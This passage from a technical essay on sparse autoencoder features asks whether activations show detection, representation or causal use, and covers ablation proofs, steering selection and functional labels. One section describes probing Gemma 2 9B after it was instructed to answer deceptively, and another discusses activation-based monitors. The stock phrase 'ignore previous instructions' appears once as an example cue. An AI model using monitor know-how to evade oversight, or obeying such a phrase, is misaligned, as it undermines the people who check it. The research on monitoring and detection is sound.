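| Feature A, firing weakly | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Feature A, firing strongly | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Feature B, firing weakly | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Feature B, firing strongly | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.02 |

At its strongest, B has only a quarter of A's effect, despite firing ten times as strongly.

How well activation ranks a whole group of features depends on how much their activations and sensitivities vary. If $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of $\ln z$ and $\ln g$, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between log activation and log KL is

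$$r = \frac{2\sigma_z}{\sqrt{4\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_g^2}}$$

When activations and sensitivities have equal standard deviations, the correlation is 0.89, very close to Picozzi's 0.896. Activation can therefore rank effects well even when sensitivities vary as widely as activations do. The correlation falls to 0.71 if activations vary half as much as sensitivities, and to 0.45 if they vary a quarter as much. Among features with identical activations, activation explains none of the differences in effect.

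Activation and causal effect can correlate strongly across a mixed sample even when features matched on activation differ widely in effect, because matching removes the variation in activation that produced the correlation. Choosing only strongly firing features also narrows that variation, so activation will tend to predict effect less well among them than in the full sample. The correlation would be lower still if the features with the highest activations tended to write in directions that later layers hardly use, as they may in models with massive activations.

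Most features that fire strongly probably have some effect on the model's output, since 14,565 of 16,384 features passed Rofin and colleagues' filter, though reconstruction error may have helped some of them pass. Passing the filter does not show which of two features has the larger effect.

Even for a single feature, stronger activation may not mean a larger causal effect when the context changes. For example, a feature might fire most strongly where the model is already nearly certain of the next word, so that ablating it there changes the output little. To measure this, a researcher would ablate one feature at many activation levels and compare contexts with similar predictions. Liu and Deng tested each feature only at its peak activation, and Cho and colleagues averaged over all positions where a feature fired, so neither experiment shows how closely a single feature's effect tracks its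 activation.

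## What feature activations are and are not evidence of

Researchers cite feature activations in support of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. For a feature that fires on harmful requests, the first claim is that the feature detects them, meaning that it fires when a request is harmful and not otherwise. The second is that the model represents harmfulness, meaning that its internal activity carries information about whether a request is harmful. The third is that the model uses the feature to produce its output, for example when it refuses.

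| Claim | Evidence needed | What activations alone can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects X | Firing on new inputs that contain X, and silence on inputs that don't | The whole claim, if the inputs are varied enough |
| The model represents X | A simple readout that recovers X from the internal activity, even when the usual cues for X are absent | Most of the claim, because a reliable detector is such a readout |
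| The model uses the feature | A change in the output when a researcher alters the feature | Only which features to test |

### Detecting and representing

A feature's label is based only on passages where the feature fired, and those passages can't show where it should have fired but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses in an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

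Tian and colleagues checked whether the generated passages were poor imitations by asking people to compare passages with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The raters judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the genuine passages, so the failures seem to be real. The share of unreliable features may be higher in the whole dictionary than in these counts, because the filters removed about four in five of the sampled features, including rare ones and ones that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

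A detector must also not fire when X is absent, and it has to do this more reliably when X is rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a feature fires on 90 percent of those passages and 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 passages it fires correctly on 90 and wrongly on 999, so only about one in 12 of its firings is correct.

The encoder is a simple function of the residual stream, so a feature that reliably detects X is good evidence that the stream contains information about X in an easily readable form. The main risk is that the feature actually detects a cue that usually accompanies X. For example, a feature that seems to detect attempts to manipulate the model might fire only on the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Testing it on harmless passages that contain the phrase, and on manipulative ones that don't, would show which it detects. The lack of a feature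 for X is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent X, since a dictionary captures only some of what the stream contains. Bal, for example, found matching features for only seven of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small.

### Why observed activations can't determine the effect of an edit

To find features that a model uses, researchers often rank them by how closely their activations track the output across many prompts, then ablate or amplify the highest-ranked ones. Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on activations and outputs do not, in general, determine how ablating or amplifying a feature will change the output.

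A small example illustrates the problem. Suppose features A and B always fire together with equal activations $a$ and $b$, and the logit of some answer is always twice that activation. At least three models would fit these observations:

| How the model computes the logit | Logit when both fire at 2 | Logit after ablating A | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| $2b$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
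| $3b - a$ | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Feature A's activation correlates perfectly with the logit in all three models, but ablating A lowers the logit in one, doesn't change it in another and raises it in the third.

The general proof builds such alternatives for any set of observations:

1. Take the activation vectors from all the observed prompts and subtract them from one another. The differences span a space of directions, $V$.
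2. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and add a term to the model's output $F$, where $x_1$ is any one of the observed activation vectors:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

3. For every observed $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. The original and altered models agree on all the data, and any statistic computed from those data is the same for both.
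4. Edit the activations. The added term changes the average effect of the edit by $\zeta\cdot\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar\Delta$ lies outside $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ gives the edit an effect of any size, positive or negative.

In the example, $V$ is the line on which $a = b$, and ablating A moves the activations off that line. Guo, Li and Chen used groups of at most 11 comparable prompts in their experiments, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions out of many thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$.

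More varied prompts help. In the example, a single prompt on which A fired without B would distinguish the three models. The proof also allows any linear term to be added to a model, including terms that training would never produce. If trained models have regularities that exclude most of these alternatives, correlations might still predict effects well. The theorem shows that correlations need some such assumption, and experiments have to determine how well they predict effects without one. Anyone who has the model's weights can still find the effect by computing a gradient or running the ablation.

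### Correlations against measured ablations

Guo, Li and Chen tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one autoencoder for each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They measured the log probability of the right answer, which, unlike KL, has a useful gradient at the unablated model. For each ablation of a single feature, they compared two predictions of the change:

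- a gradient estimate, from attribution patching
- a probe estimate, from a linear fit of the answer's log probability to the activity along the feature's decoder direction at the final position

Among ablations that changed the answer's probability, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, while the probe estimate did in only 17 to 35 percent.

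The probe seems to do worse than chance mainly because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. The probe uses only the final position, where many features never fire, so it often predicts exactly zero. Guo, Li and Chen also fitted probes to averages over all positions, which removed nearly all of these zeros. The new predictions still disagreed in sign with the gradient estimate for 16 to 54 percent of features. In the two Gemma models they disagreed for around half, which is no better than guessing.

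They also derive an exact formula for the probe's error. If $\rho$ is the change that the probe predicts and $\alpha$ is the first-order effect of the edit, then

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ arises when the output depends nonlinearly on the activations, so that a slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average slope at those prompts. The term $c$ arises when the edit changes something other than what varies with the probe's reading. For instance, in the model that computes $2b$, a probe on A would attribute B's effect to A. The term $c$ also arises when the edit is made at positions the probe doesn't read. The term $e$ arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, which can happen in ablation because the edit depends on the activation. In the ablation tests, $s$ and $c$ made up 89 to 98 percent of the combined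 size of the terms.

A ranking based on feature activations can be misleading about which features most affect the output. For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 features for this task, scoring them by how their activations relate to the output while allowing for dependence among the features. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the vector removed was only a quarter as long.

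Given these probabilities, the KL is at least about 0.006 nats for the 23rd feature and 0.00003 for the top one. The second value is only a lower bound, so the top-ranked feature could still have affected other words. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule required the gradient method to have done better on the task, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

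The broader comparisons, across 28 combinations of model and task, are more informative. The researchers checked how often each score identified the feature with the largest response per unit of steering. When they steered each feature by its maximum activation, the gradient score ranked that feature first in 16 cases and the statistical method did so in 3, about as many as random choice would.

The gap was smaller for whole sets of up to ten features, ablated on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by simple correlation in all 28 cases. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the statistical method in 23 cases, but the average advantage was uncertain, and in Gemma 2 2B the statistical method did better on average. Activations and outputs together can therefore be enough to find a useful group of candidates, even when they aren't enough to identify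 which feature in the group has the largest effect.

Gradient estimates are also limited because they capture only the first-order effect. In the ablation tests, their correlation with the measured changes was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama, but about 0.6 in the Gemma models. When steering reached five times a feature's maximum activation, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features. The results cover only one layer of each model and short tasks with a known answer, and only 23 of the feature-task pairs came from Llama.

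### A truth probe and the features behind it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Devesh Tiwari, Camille Davis and colleagues compared what a model represents with what it uses, both on a single task. They gave instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B factual statements to judge true or false and told it to answer deceptively. They fitted a probe, a single direction in the layer-20 residual stream, to separate true statements from false ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

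The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder at that layer in two ways. One ranking used the alignment of each feature's decoder direction with the probe. The other used the average size of the gradient of the True-minus-False logit difference with respect to the feature's activation. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

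They then ablated sets of equal size and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

- features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 features removed, and 27 percent with 54
- features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent
- random features flipped 1 percent

The features aligned only with the probe changed the probe's reading by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. So they carried much of the signal the probe measures, but had less influence on the answer.

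The size of the gap depends on the test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, ablating the shared set flipped 12.2 percent of answers and ablating the probe-only set flipped 8.5 percent. The random sets are also a weak control, because the researchers matched them only by number of features, and most random features would have been inactive at the position tested.

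In one comparison, activations helped identify features that affect the model's answers. A set of 16 features chosen by gradient alone flipped 5.4 percent of answers, while a set chosen by how much each feature contributed to the probe's reading, which combines alignment with activation, flipped 17.6 percent. Removing the probe's entire direction from the residual stream flipped about 18 percent.

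The gradient ranking was calculated differently from the gradient estimates that succeeded in the previous experiments, which may explain its poor result. Guo, Li and Chen multiplied the gradient by the change that the ablation would make, which depends on the activation. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, so a feature could rank high even if it hardly ever fired. A ranking that ignores either the activation or the direction will include many features with little effect.

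The researchers also reported KL, a finer measure than flipped answers. Ablating the shared set gave a mean KL of 0.11 nats, ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe gave 0.05, and ablating random sets gave almost nothing. The aligned features had a smaller effect than the shared set even though their writes made up 13.9 percent of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared set.

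In one test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features turned 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, so the features evidently pushed the model towards answering True. Removing them didn't make it honest, as the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent.

### Choosing features for steering

Steering depends entirely on how a feature affects the model's output, so a label based on where the feature fires is a poor guide to which features will work for steering. Arad and colleagues proposed choosing features by output score, which measures the effect of amplifying a feature. Their feature for "primary" scored close to zero.

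*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this selection on 90 autoencoders from three models. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

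| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised the steering score by 71 to 80 percent, but the best result in the table is only a fifth of the maximum.

The last row uses a method that Wang and colleagues introduced. They amplify one feature and measure how the model's confidence changes, with confidence defined over the $k$ most probable tokens as

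$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

They then select features with the largest change in either direction. This resembles a KL score for amplification, but it measures only how concentrated the prediction is. If amplifying a feature swapped the probabilities of "school" (0.7) and "care" (0.2) in the earlier example, $C_k$ would stay the same, but the KL would be 0.63 nats.

The paper reports a 52.52 percent improvement over output-score selection, but the averages in the table imply about 30 percent. The higher figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual autoencoders. Part of the gain may come from trying several subsets of features for each autoencoder and keeping the one that steered best.

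Before any selection, interpretability, scored by the usual check of labels against activating texts, was weakly related to steering. Across the 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65 percent of the time. The comparison is between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't measure whether a feature with a clear label steers better than other features in the same dictionary.

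Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the most effective steering features. They base this on a correlation of −0.069, indistinguishable from zero, between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection. But an autoencoder that steered well before selection has less room for a large percentage gain. A better test would be to correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection.

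### Labelling features by what they do

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Activating the feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its label scored only 0.6 on a test in which a language model has to pick out activating texts.

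They suggest this is because describing such a feature by its inputs requires summarising everything that leads the model to predict a word about reputation, whereas describing its effect only requires noticing which words appear.

To score descriptions of effects, Paulo and colleagues generate text with and without an intervention on the feature. They then measure how much more probable a language model finds the description $z$ after reading the altered text:

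$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model would repeat the same few words. Interventions are therefore compared at a fixed average KL divergence from the model's ordinary output.

Scores for descriptions of a feature's effects were slightly negatively correlated with scores for labels based on its inputs. If anything, features that researchers would normally set aside as uninterpretable were a little easier to describe by their effects. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention to reach a given KL divergence, so the effect-description score measures how easy an effect is to describe, not how large it is in ordinary text.

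### Detectors that the model doesn't use

A feature with a KL-ablation score of zero can still be a good detector. Liu and Deng point out that ablation is the wrong test of what a feature reads, because it tests what the feature writes. The encoder computes the activation before the ablation removes anything, so the score doesn't measure how accurately the feature responds to its input.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B give a reason to evaluate the two separately. In the first layers, many features had encoder vectors that matched a coherent group of input words, but almost none had decoder directions that favoured a coherent group of output words. By the last layer, more than half of all features favoured such a group of output words, while encoder matches were negligible. The early features may still act through attention, but they show that a feature can be easy to interpret on the input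 side even when its decoder direction is uninformative.

Monitoring depends only on a feature's activation. A system that flags harmful requests can raise an alarm when the activation passes a threshold, without using the decoder. The truth probe illustrates why such a readout can be valuable. It separated true from false statements almost perfectly, while the model, which had been instructed to deceive, answered only 40 percent correctly. The probe's direction did influence the model's answers, but the features most aligned with it had only a modest effect, and they contributed more to the probe's reading than the shared features did.

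An inert feature can be used to detect a type of content in the input if it is sensitive enough and raises few false alarms, whether or not the model uses it. To predict what the model is about to do, a feature has to track whatever produces the behaviour. An inert feature can do this only through a correlation, which may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier arguments that causal evidence holds up better when the data change. An inert detector therefore needs testing on the inputs where people will rely on it. It also can't be used to correct the behaviour, since ablating it doesn't change the output.

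### What a functional label should report

A functional label describes what a feature does as well as where it fires. The following one is invented:

> This feature fires on about 1 token in 4,000 of news text, mainly in reports on elections. It fired on 8 of 10 new passages from election reports and on 3 of 1,000 passages about other subjects. Its decoder direction promotes the names of months and weekdays. Ablating the feature where it fires gives a mean KL of 0.04 nats (median 0.01, 300 tokens), compared with a mean of 0.002 for control features that wrote vectors of similar length at the same tokens. Ablation makes the names of months less likely. The tests covered only news text and the next token.

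A conventional label would contain little more than "reports on elections".

A description of when a feature fires should cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the top-activating examples were more specific but less useful for identifying text that activated the feature weakly. Labels written from examples sampled across the whole activation range covered more cases but could become too vague. Stating the range used to write the description lets readers judge which problem is more likely.

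We can use a feature's write direction to predict its effect on the model, then test the prediction by ablating the feature. For many features, the prediction is a list of words the feature makes more likely. For a feature that acts through attention, it is more useful to predict which attention head responds to what the feature writes.

A KL divergence should come with a matched control and a statement of which baseline run was used, the order of the two distributions and which tokens were averaged. A list of the tokens whose probabilities changed, drawn from several contexts, then shows whether the prediction from the write direction was right.

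Labels based on ablation effects cost more to produce than labels based on inputs. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline could write input-based labels for a million features for about $200, whereas each ablation needs its own run through the model's later layers. It makes sense to measure effects for the features a conclusion depends on and to mark the remaining labels as describing only when a feature fires.

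The same format works for a feature with no measurable effect. Its label might read "fires on election reports; ablation did not change next-token predictions in news text". Someone could still use that feature in a classifier but would look for a different one to steer the model.
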